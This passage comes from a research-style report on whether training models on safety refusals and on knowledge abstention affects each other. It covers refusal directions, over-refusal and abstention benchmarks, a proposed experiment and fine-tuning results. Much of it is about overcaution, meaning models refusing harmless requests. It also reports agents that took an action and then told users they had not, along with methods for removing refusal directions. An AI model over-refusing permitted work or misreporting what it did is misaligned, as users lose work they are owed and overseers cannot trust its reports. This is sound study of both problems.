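| Safety refusal and knowledge abstention | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, maximum | 0.183 | 43% |
| Safety refusal and knowledge abstention | Qwen3-4B | 0.190 | 44% |
| Safety refusal and recognising impossible requests | 11 models, mean | 0.087 | 29% |

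Removing the safety direction would also leave most of the common part in place. Under the same assumptions, knowledge abstention would lose a share of its common part equal to the cosine, or about 5% at a cosine of 0.049. The survival of knowledge abstention in Aaliyan's test is therefore expected whether or not there is a common act.

The Qwen3-4B figure comes from Itai and colleagues, who found that intervening on either direction changed the other behaviour despite the low cosine similarity. They also found that directions computed from closely matched pairs of requests had larger effects than directions computed from unrelated datasets, so a test with poorly matched requests can miss a real effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also report a mixed result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, where removing a safety direction left refusal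 rates of about 30 to 50% in non-safety categories.

Experiments limited to safety refusals give the clearest example of a model representing the trigger for a refusal separately from the refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that marks where the assistant should begin. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by what the model would do, so a harmful request that it was about to carry out resembled a harmless one.

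They computed a direction for harmfulness from the first place and one for refusal from the second. In Llama 2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the model could be made to refuse a request without treating it as harmful.

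In a post on the work, Zhao and colleagues add that the harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, while the refusal directions are more consistent. Within safety, then, several triggers seem to lead to much the same refusal. They did not examine whether not knowing the answer leads to it too. A reader of the post objected that "No" is a proper answer to the question about the cake, and that a model that was really refusing would have declined to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly produces words of refusal, and left open whether a model has a more general concept of declining.

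Declining in the same way across different tasks can be useful. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) sorted training questions by whether a model's own answer was right, then taught it to express certainty on the questions it had answered correctly and uncertainty on the rest. The model also became better at holding back on kinds of question it had not trained on, and the researchers called refusal a "meta-skill" that generalises across tasks. That skill might have helped Du and Hu's models with the undefined cotangent. But the R-Tuning experiments concerned questions that a model cannot answer reliably, or that have no good answer, so they support generalisation only among questions declined out of uncertainty. Someone who thinks a model keeps the two behaviours apart can accept this without expecting training on "I don't know" to affect how the model responds to lock-picking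 requests, or the reverse.

The measurements of angles and features also describe models at one point in training, and further training can change the connections. *HARC* (2026) confirms that harmfulness and refusal are separable, then presents a fine-tuning method that deliberately couples them to make safety refusals more robust. A developer who pools the rewards for declining might couple other triggers to refusal by accident, even in a model whose directions started almost at right angles.

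## How cross-effects can be measured and what current benchmarks miss

To find out whether training has coupled two kinds of non-compliance, a researcher needs two rates for each kind: how often the model declines requests it should decline, and how often it declines similar requests it should carry out. Mistaken safety refusals are called over-refusals, and mistaken knowledge abstentions are called over-abstentions. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test requests with a scoring rule) exist for both kinds of non-compliance, but different groups built them for different purposes.

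### Over-refusal benchmarks

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others concern violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then edited the questions slightly to produce 200 unsafe ones, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe set helps identify models that do well on the safe set by answering everything.

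Two of the researchers read each response and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number. On those questions, saying that Garfield has no immigration status because he is a cartoon cat counted as compliance, while "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" counted as refusal.

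Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model produce 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five requests that look risky but are harmless. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three large models had refused. Another 600 harmful prompts serve as a check. The researchers scored the full set by searching responses for stock refusal phrases. For the hard and harmful sets, GPT-4 classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both types of refusal counted equally.

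Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means the models rank identically on both and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models gain safety by also refusing more safe prompts. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus, which refused 98% of the harmful prompts and 91% of the hard safe ones, to Llama 3.1 70B, which refused 70% and 3%.

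This correlation shows that declining can spread beyond its target, but only from correct safety refusals to mistaken ones, and it does not involve "I don't know" responses. The 32 models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation cannot show what a single change in training would do. The trade-off is not fixed either, since the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and only 12.7% of the hard safe ones, although it was also one of the three models that voted on which prompts were safe.

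*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses models in opposing roles to write harder prompts. One model writes a harmless request that looks harmful, and a second judges whether it is really unsafe. The request is kept only if at least one model from a separate pool refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. Human annotators helped select about 1,100 requests for the test set. Scoring again uses three classes, but "safe partial compliance", which means engaging with the request but leaving out anything harmful, counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. Among the 29 models tested in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the harmless requests, or 99.7% if partial compliance counts. GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half.

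Zhang and colleagues also found that the same group of models refused, on average, 6.2% of prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% in XSTest and 40.5% in FalseReject. An over-refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and a cross-effect has to be measured as a change in that rate on the same prompts.

### Abstention benchmarks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at a stated dose per kilogram. A small Llama model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

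The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average of the 20 models, at 71%. Size made little difference: Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. A version of the Qwen model trained further to reason step by step scored only 43%. Precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, was close to 100% on most datasets, so over-abstention was rare.

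Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, covers newer ones with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of declining on the questions it does not answer correctly.

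This rate varies widely. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its net score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only 9%, so it answered wrongly instead of declining on roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right. A low rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

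The hallucination rate also doesn't measure over-abstention. One way to estimate it is to tell the model that declining earns no credit and count how many more questions it gets right. When Kalai and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5-mini, they found that the model had been declining about six questions in every hundred that it could get right, though some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

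Abstaining is harder to score for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record, so that the agent should complete one and hold back on the other. The agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. For tasks that change something, such as cancelling a flight, a program checks the log to see whether the agent took the critical action. A judge model also reads the agent's final message.

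The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Similar total scores can therefore hide opposite tendencies. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they had not.

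### What the scores leave out

Suppose a model responds to the ambiguous question about *Casino Royale* with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The judge in AbstentionBench can only answer "yes" or "no", so it cannot record that a clarifying question would have been better. For questions with a false premise, the judge's instructions give a similar stock refusal as an example of appropriate abstention. AgentAbstain accepts either a refusal or a clarification request as valid abstention.

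The opposite confusion can arise in OR-Bench, because its list of refusal phrases includes "I don't have" and "I'm unable to", which are also natural ways to report a missing fact or tool. Its GPT-4 judge sorts responses into three classes that don't record why the model declined either. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) still use these classes in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. Cui and colleagues themselves call refusal "a false binary" and ask for finer definitions.

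Under these scoring rules, a cross-effect could look like progress. If safety training made a model give the stock refusal to anything unusual, its recall on AbstentionBench would rise. Precision might reveal the problem, but only if the answerable questions also looked unusual enough to trigger the refusal. AbstentionBench does not measure changes in safety refusals, because Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately left out the safety portion of one of their source datasets.

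Five models appear in both OR-Bench and AbstentionBench, so their published results allow a rough comparison across kinds.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Hard safe prompts refused (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99 | 88 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 31 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 13 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 6 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 3 | 64 |

Across the five models, over-refusal ranges from 3% to 88%, but abstention recall varies by no more than five points. If a single tendency toward caution governed both behaviours, Gemini, which had the 88% rate, should also have abstained far more often than the others. It did not, but this is weak evidence against such a tendency. Five models is a small sample, the two research groups may have tested different versions of some of them, and Gemini's over-refusal rate is inflated because OR-Bench selected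 its hard prompts partly from those that Gemini had refused.

Checking the stated reason for a refusal would remove much of the ambiguity. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this by introducing flaws into answerable questions and their accompanying passages. For example, it changes "the East India Company" to "the company" in a question and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. The model must either answer or return one of six refusal codes, such as "ambiguous", "contradictory" or "missing". A refusal counts as correct only if the code matches the flaw. To test for excessive caution, some versions contain a flaw so slight that the model should still answer.

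Noticing that something was wrong and naming the problem were separable skills. On questions with several documents, even leading models gave the right reason less than half the time. All six reason codes concern uncertainty, so the test would need at least one code for objections to measure cross-effects with safety refusals.

An observation from XSTest suggests such a code would be useful. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon. With its original system prompt, which stressed safety, it called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer. Röttger and colleagues describe this as anecdotal, but it means that a safety instruction can lead a model to give a reason meant for unclear requests.

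### A table of cross-effects

A better measurement would test every kind of non-compliance after training on each one. The rows of the table are the kinds trained and the columns are the kinds tested. Each cell holds three numbers:

- the change in correct non-compliance, whatever reason the model gives
- the change in mistaken non-compliance, on matched requests that it should carry out
- the change in right reasons, as a share of the correct non-compliance

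Each trained model is compared with a control that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary requests, because any further training can change how often a model declines. In the invented example below, the first row gives the control's rates in per cent, and the other rows give changes from those rates in percentage points. A full table would have two more rows, for training on clarification requests and on capability refusals.

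| Kind trained | Clarification requests | Knowledge abstention | Capability refusals | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 50 / 5 / 90 | 60 / 10 / 90 | 70 / 5 / 90 | 80 / 10 / 95 |
| Safety refusals | 0 / 0 / −40 | +15 / +10 / −10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | +15 / +5 / 0 |
| Knowledge abstention | +15 / 0 / 0 | +20 / +5 / 0 | +5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / −20 |

Training on safety refusals raised refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95%, as intended, but also raised over-refusal by 5 points. Knowledge abstention rose from 60% to 75%, which AbstentionBench's main score would show as an improvement. But over-abstention doubled from 10% to 20%, so the model may just have become more likely to decline any factual question.

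Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates a change in readiness from a change in the ability to tell cases apart. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(correct rate) − z(mistaken rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For knowledge abstention, the control has d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. After safety training, d′ is almost the same, at 0.67 − (−0.84) = 1.51. The model's threshold for answering has moved, but the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know, as the arithmetic of a pooled bonus would predict.

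In the clarification column, the model declines or queries as many vague requests after safety training as before, but the share of those responses that give the right reason falls from 90% to 50%. It now often gives a stock refusal where it used to ask which film the user meant. A yes-or-no judge would miss this change.

Training on knowledge abstention raises correct responses to vague requests by 15 points with no extra mistakes, as would be expected if the model had learned a general skill of knowing when to hold back. Safety refusals stay at 80%, but more of them give the wrong reason, such as claiming not to know how to pick a lock. A user might take that as an invitation to supply the missing information.

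### The missing experiment

To test whether a pooled signal causes such changes, a researcher would train copies of one model on the same prompts and candidate responses, changing only the scores. For the *Casino Royale* question, the candidates might be a clarifying question about which film the user means, a stock refusal, and a date given without comment. The pooled signal gives 1 point each to the clarifying question and the stock refusal, and 0 to the date. The typed signal gives a point only to the clarifying question. When the user specifies the 2006 film, both signals reward only the correct date.

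The typed signal also rewards fewer declining responses, which alone might make the copy trained on it decline less. To control for this, the researcher can train a third copy that receives as many points for declining as the typed copy, but assign them at random among the declining responses so that they carry no information about the reason for declining.

The experiment also needs to control for the amount of refusal data. All copies would start from the same mix of the four kinds and ordinary requests. To fill the safety row of the table, the researcher would add a fixed number of safety examples under each signal and compare the result with a copy given as many extra ordinary examples. Repeating this with a smaller and a larger number would show whether a cross-effect grows with the amount of refusal data.

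Every version also needs several training runs, perhaps five, with different random seeds. A difference between two single runs might be due to chance, as with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. More test prompts would not solve this, because they would only measure the same two runs more precisely. The test prompts should come in matched pairs, as in XSTest and AgentAbstain, and the people or models judging the responses should not be told which signal each copy received.

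The results would help decide between the arguments for and against pooling. If over-abstention rises after extra safety training under the pooled signal but not under the typed one, pooling is the likely cause. If it rises equally under both, the behaviours probably share something inside the model that typed scores do not separate. If it rises under neither, the model has learned to distinguish the requests using only the prompts, at least for this mix of data.

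A standard formula gives the number of test prompts needed to detect a rise in mistaken non-compliance from p₁ to p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per arm. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 is a sensible target. A test using XSTest's 250 safe questions would detect such a rise only about 40% of the time. The test sets of FalseReject and OR-Bench are large enough, but only for measuring over-refusal.

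If both copies respond to the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt may reduce the number of prompts needed. Testing whether the cross-effect is larger under the pooled signal needs about twice the original number, because it compares two changes, each with its own error. The full table also contains 32 changes in correct and mistaken rates. At the 5% level, one or two of these would look significant by chance, so the researcher should name the most important cells in advance.

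Judge errors add even more to the number of prompts needed. The published accuracy figures for AbstentionBench's judge imply that it misses about 17% of abstentions and wrongly labels about 9% of other responses as abstentions. With that judge, a true rise from 10% to 15% would be measured as a rise from about 16% to 20%, and detecting it would take roughly 1,700 prompts per arm.

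## Whether training one kind of non-compliance changes the others

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full, but several groups have trained or steered a model towards one kind of response and then tested another. Their results fill some cells of the table. None of the groups varied the signal while keeping the data fixed, so the results can show that changing one kind of response affects another, but not that a pooled signal caused the effect.

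### From one factual question to another

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain too often, even when the training data includes no safety data. The usual method replaces a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that this cut accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. The model lost more than a third of its right answers on both, although the training data used "I don't know" for only one reason.

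Zhu and colleagues blame two conflicts in the data. One arises because a model may know who directed one obscure film but not another, so two questions with nearly identical internal representations get opposite labels. They found many such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Under the simplified formula for s(x), a training step that teaches "I don't know" on one of these questions has almost the same effect on the other.

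The labels also go out of date. When Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the exam questions where that chance had been below 50%. A fixed "I don't know" label would then teach the model to decline questions it was getting better at. Their method, CRaFT, drops questions on which the model improves during this brief fine-tuning. Among the rest, it uses "I don't know" only for those where the model was both wrong and unsure.

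In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to decline one narrow type of question also makes it decline quite different ones. They had a large model write about 2,000 questions from news articles that postdated its training, such as one asking for last month's unemployment rate in Australia. Each came with a short refusal explaining the problem with the date. They mixed these into Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions with almost no refusals, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

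Compared with a model trained on Alpaca alone, the new model declined about 15% of TriviaQA questions instead of almost none. It also declined about 50% of the requests in CoCoNot, up from about 40%. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline for various reasons, so that second increase is welcome. As few as 200 refusals were enough to raise both rates. The refusals all concerned dates and explained why, so declining spread even though the developer had pooled nothing. (CoCoNot includes safety requests, but the result combines them with incomplete and unanswerable ones, so it does not show whether safety refusals changed.)

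Adding one contrast example for every refusal stopped the spread to both sets. Each contrast example was a question that gave the full date of an event between 1990 and 2020. Jain and colleagues wanted to avoid summarising copyrighted articles, so they told the model that wrote the answers to make up information if necessary. Training on such answers might keep refusals down partly by teaching the model to guess, which a refusal rate would not reveal.

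In a separate experiment, training a model on about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals of every kind at once raised the share of harmless lookalike requests it refused from 1.3% to 31.8%. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples reduced that share to 18.2%. The experiment did not include training on each kind of refusal alone, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from mixing them.

The effect also depends on the training method. Adding the refusals about dates to supervised fine-tuning raised correct refusals of such questions from 12% to 67%, while adding them to direct preference optimization gave only 22%. How far non-compliance spreads in supervised fine-tuning experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how far it spreads under preference-based rewards, which are the main concern of the case for mixing.

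### Between knowledge abstention and safety refusal

Son and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned three chat models on each kind of non-compliance separately, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. They built the knowledge data with CRaFT and took the safety data from FalseReject, whose training set teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-5 judged the responses. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. Its harmful requests come from AdvBench and its harmless ones from the safe half of XSTest.

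| Training | TriviaQA right (%) | TriviaQA declined (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 45 / 68 | 17 / 25 / 12 | 21 / 12 / 57 | 26 / 35 / 83 |
| Knowledge only | 52 / 44 / 53 | 40 / 45 / 37 | 31 / 24 / 70 | 60 / 55 / 69 |
| Safety only | 49 / 39 / 45 | 32 / 40 / 42 | 65 / 55 / 70 | 12 / 20 / 80 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57 / 45 / 67 | 30 / 44 / 24 | 69 / 64 / 73 | 15 / 18 / 32 |
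| Safety, then knowledge | 42 / 41 / 44 | 50 / 44 / 45 | 95 / 95 / 92 | 75 / 66 / 84 |
| Both, shuffled together | 38 / 40 / 43 | 48 / 41 / 41 | 71 / 62 / 65 | 16 / 22 / 36 |

Safety training alone made all three models decline more quiz questions, by 15 to 30 percentage points. In Llama and Qwen, it also reduced refusals of harmless requests. FalseReject's contrast examples seem to have kept the models from refusing requests that resembled those examples, but not from declining quiz questions, which did not resemble them.

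More abstention could be an improvement if it mostly replaced wrong answers. The next table estimates the share of extra refusals that replaced right answers, from the net changes in right and declined answers. If the extra refusals had been spread randomly across the questions a model used to answer, this share would match the proportion of those answers that were right.

| Model | Share expected at random | After safety training | After knowledge training |
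|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 96% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 76% | 59% |

After safety training, only Qwen's new refusals fell mainly on questions it had been getting wrong. Gemma's fell more or less at random, and Llama's fell almost entirely on questions it had been getting right. These proportions are approximate because fine-tuning may also have changed what the models knew. An ideal learner with a higher confidence threshold would stop giving its least certain answers first, but neither Llama nor Gemma did that. Knowledge training added at least as many refusals as safety training in Llama and Qwen, and in all three models a larger share of them fell on questions the model had been getting wrong.

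Effects in the other direction were less consistent. After training only on "I don't know", Llama refused 60% of the harmless requests, up from 26%, and Qwen refused 55%, up from 35%. Both also refused about 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests, as expected if they had become more cautious in general. But Gemma refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so the training improved its safety refusals on both counts.

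The order of training made a large difference. When safety training came before knowledge training, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 62.9% to 46.6%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 65.5% to 35.3%. When knowledge training came first, the scores stayed close to their starting points, at 61.8% and 66.6%. Accuracy on TriviaQA followed a similar pattern, although Llama still lost about 6 points with knowledge first. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses responses in general before knowledge training can make refusals more selective.

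The over-refusals may also have occurred because the last stage of training had the most influence. Models that finished on the safety data had just been trained to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, unlike models that finished on the knowledge data. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 12% after the safety stage to 75% after the knowledge stage. When the two datasets were shuffled together, the harmless lookalikes appeared throughout training and over-refusal stayed fairly low.

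The order of training also changed whether safety training raised or lowered factual accuracy. Safety training took the original Llama from 63% right on TriviaQA to 49%, but it took the knowledge-trained Llama from 52% to 57%. A single row of the cross-effect table would not capture this effect, because it depends on what the model learned beforehand.

Of these variants, shuffling both datasets together is the closest to a pooled signal, and it left Llama and Gemma with the fewest right answers. But each dataset kept its own target responses, so the two shared a training run but not labels or wording. Son and colleagues also trained no control on ordinary requests, and they give one figure per variant without showing how much it would vary between runs.

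### When a model becomes more truthful

A developer can also reduce false statements by making a model more accurate, without teaching it to say "I don't know". Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested how this affects safety refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a very small add-on that makes the model give wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The add-on amounts to a single direction in the model's activations, so they could steer the model in the opposite direction to make it more truthful.

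| Strength of steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA right (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy on the questions rose by 12 percentage points, but it gave unsafe replies to three quarters of the harmful requests in AdvBench. At strength 2, unsafe replies were still below 3%, but accuracy had risen by only about a point. No setting combined a large gain in truthfulness with a small loss of safety. Two published methods for making models more truthful also raised the share of unsafe replies. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to parts of the model that contribute to both behaviours.

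This result is weak evidence against "I don't know" training, because the steering pushes the model towards correct answers and the accuracy score does not record how often the model declined. The model may have become more willing to answer in general. If so, a method that reduced false statements through abstention could have the opposite effect on safety. The table also has no figures for steering in a random direction at the same strength. A strong enough push can disrupt trained behaviour whatever its direction, although the rising accuracy suggests that this one did more than damage the model.

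Fine-tuning on data that contains no refusals can also weaken safety. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on harmless common-sense questions, unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 9.2% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 9.9% on StrongReject. With a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes far fewer parameters, the rates were 2.9% and 1.0%. The cross-effect table therefore needs a control trained on ordinary requests.

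The two studies also report conflicting baselines for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Son and colleagues found that it refused only 21% of AdvBench prompts, while Mahmoud and colleagues found unsafe content in fewer than 1% of its replies. A reply can be safe without counting as a refusal, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

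### When a model knows more about the hazard

Knowledge can also affect safety refusals because a model has to recognise what makes a request dangerous. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied this in biology, where hazardous and ordinary questions share much of their vocabulary. They began with plain refusal training, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on refusals of hazardous questions and on ordinary data.

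The model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, as intended. But its average accuracy on ordinary exam questions in biology, virology and non-technical subjects also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. In virology it refused 97 of 166 ordinary questions. Counting only right answers would make these refusals look like lost knowledge. A combined score for safety and usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1, varied widely between three training runs, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

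Lee and colleagues then tried a method they call token inoculation. They continued the model's pretraining on biology texts with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the model to refuse hazardous questions when the marker was absent and answer them when it was present. In normal use the developer never adds the marker, so the model should refuse. Accuracy on the hazardous test fell to 17.9%, which is higher than under plain refusal training. But accuracy on the ordinary exams stayed at 74.2%, and the model refused only 33 of the 166 virology questions.

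To test whether the retained knowledge was responsible, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100% and kept the refusal data the same. They measured selectivity as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on ordinary questions to the rate on hazardous ones, so a model that refused 90% of hazardous questions and 18% of ordinary ones would score 0.8. Across 24 runs, models that could answer more hazardous questions when the marker was present also tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

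That correlation is moderate. The researchers randomly assigned the share of correct answers, but the correlation is with how much the model retained. Wrong answers might also have made refusals less selective for another reason, such as noisier training data. The finding is still evidence against the idea that keeping a model ignorant is an easy way to make it safe. A model that knows little about viruses may be less able to distinguish a student's question from a dangerous one, and may refuse both.

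Token inoculation provides an example of a model learning two responses to the same question and using the context to choose between them. It does not train knowledge abstention or compare pooled rewards with typed ones.

### Where caution failed to spread

In an experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), training a model to say "I don't know" did not seem to teach it a general habit of caution, because the behaviour disappeared after a small change in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports that half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They concluded that the behaviour depended on the instruction, and recommended that developers put one in the system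 prompt.

The training had worked when the instruction was present. For short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, declining 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, with a penalty of 0.2 for a badly formatted response. By the threshold formula, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. In their preferred version of the training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% on SimpleQA, where it had been right only 2.7% of the time. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% while right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so abstaining more did not require giving fewer right answers.

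If training on "I don't know" does not carry over to similar questions without the instruction, it seems unlikely to carry over to requests for lock-picking tutorials. But Wang and colleagues did not test safety refusals, and their use of reinforcement learning could also explain the zero result. If the model never said "I don't know" without being told to, there was no such response to reward, as with Granite on open-ended maths problems. The experiments by Zhu, Jain and Son in which declining spread used supervised fine-tuning, which supplies the response for the model to learn.

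In another part of the same study, caution did spread to a new format. Qwen3-4B had learned to decline only on short questions, but after training it also declined about 30% of the requests in a test of long factual answers. The model could therefore generalise abstention to some extent, even though it depended on the instruction.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, found that training greatly increased abstention with no sign of indiscriminate refusal. They trained each of three vision-language models on 10,000 examples, using four different methods, and tested them on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of these questions that the models declined from 14–35% to 88–95%. Some preference-based methods had much smaller effects, and one of them, SimPO, raised the share by no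 more than about 6 points.

As a control, they asked every trained model to explain what was in each of 176 images. None refused, so the true refusal rate for such requests is probably below about 2%. Accuracy on 650 questions from MMMU, a set of university-level problems with images, did not change detectably. If the models had begun declining 15% of answerable questions, as Jain and colleagues' model did with TriviaQA, accuracy on MMMU would probably have fallen noticeably, unless the format of the test discouraged declining.

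None of the trained models cited safety as a reason for declining the unanswerable questions. This is weak evidence that training left safety refusals unchanged, because the questions were harmless and the original models had not cited safety on them either. The experiment included no harmful requests or harmless requests that resemble them, so it could not detect the changes that Son and colleagues saw on XSTest.

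The high abstention rates include responses that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer, which made up to 33% of cases, depending on the model and method. "The image does not show this" followed by a guess is not really an abstention, but the increases remained when Suresh and colleagues excluded those responses.

They also tested a safety instruction on the untrained models, telling them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. On the same unanswerable questions, it raised refusals in the smallest model by 10 to 13 points, depending on whether it came before or after the question. Few of those refusals mentioned safety, and the rest gave other reasons or none. In the largest increase, from 13.9% to 27.1% of questions, safety refusals accounted for only 1.3 points. The other two models changed less, and one declined slightly less often.

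The image descriptions were an easy control, since almost any picture allows some description. A harder control would pair each unanswerable question with a similar question about something visible in the same image. For example, a model that should decline to say what a man in a photograph does for a living should still answer when he is wearing a firefighter's uniform.

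## Whether the kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism

When Son and colleagues trained three models on safety data, all three also began to decline more quiz questions. A shared mechanism inside the models would explain this. But Aaliyan's measurements are evidence against one: the directions for safety refusal and knowledge abstention had a mean cosine of only 0.049 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other studies from 2026 found much more overlap, with a cosine of up to 0.79 in a closely related model. Knowing exactly what a refusal direction measures helps in judging between these results.

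### How researchers compute and test a direction

As explained earlier, a refusal direction compares a model's average activations on two sets of requests: D⁺, which it should decline, and D⁻, which it should answer. If x(q) stands for the activations for request q at one layer and one position in the text, usually near the end of the prompt, the direction is:

r = (mean of x(q) over D⁺) − (mean of x(q) over D⁻)

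Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. This makes it possible to apply directions for different kinds of refusal at the same strength.

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model is responding. They can add m units of the direction, or remove it altogether:

adding: x′ = x + m r̂

removing: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

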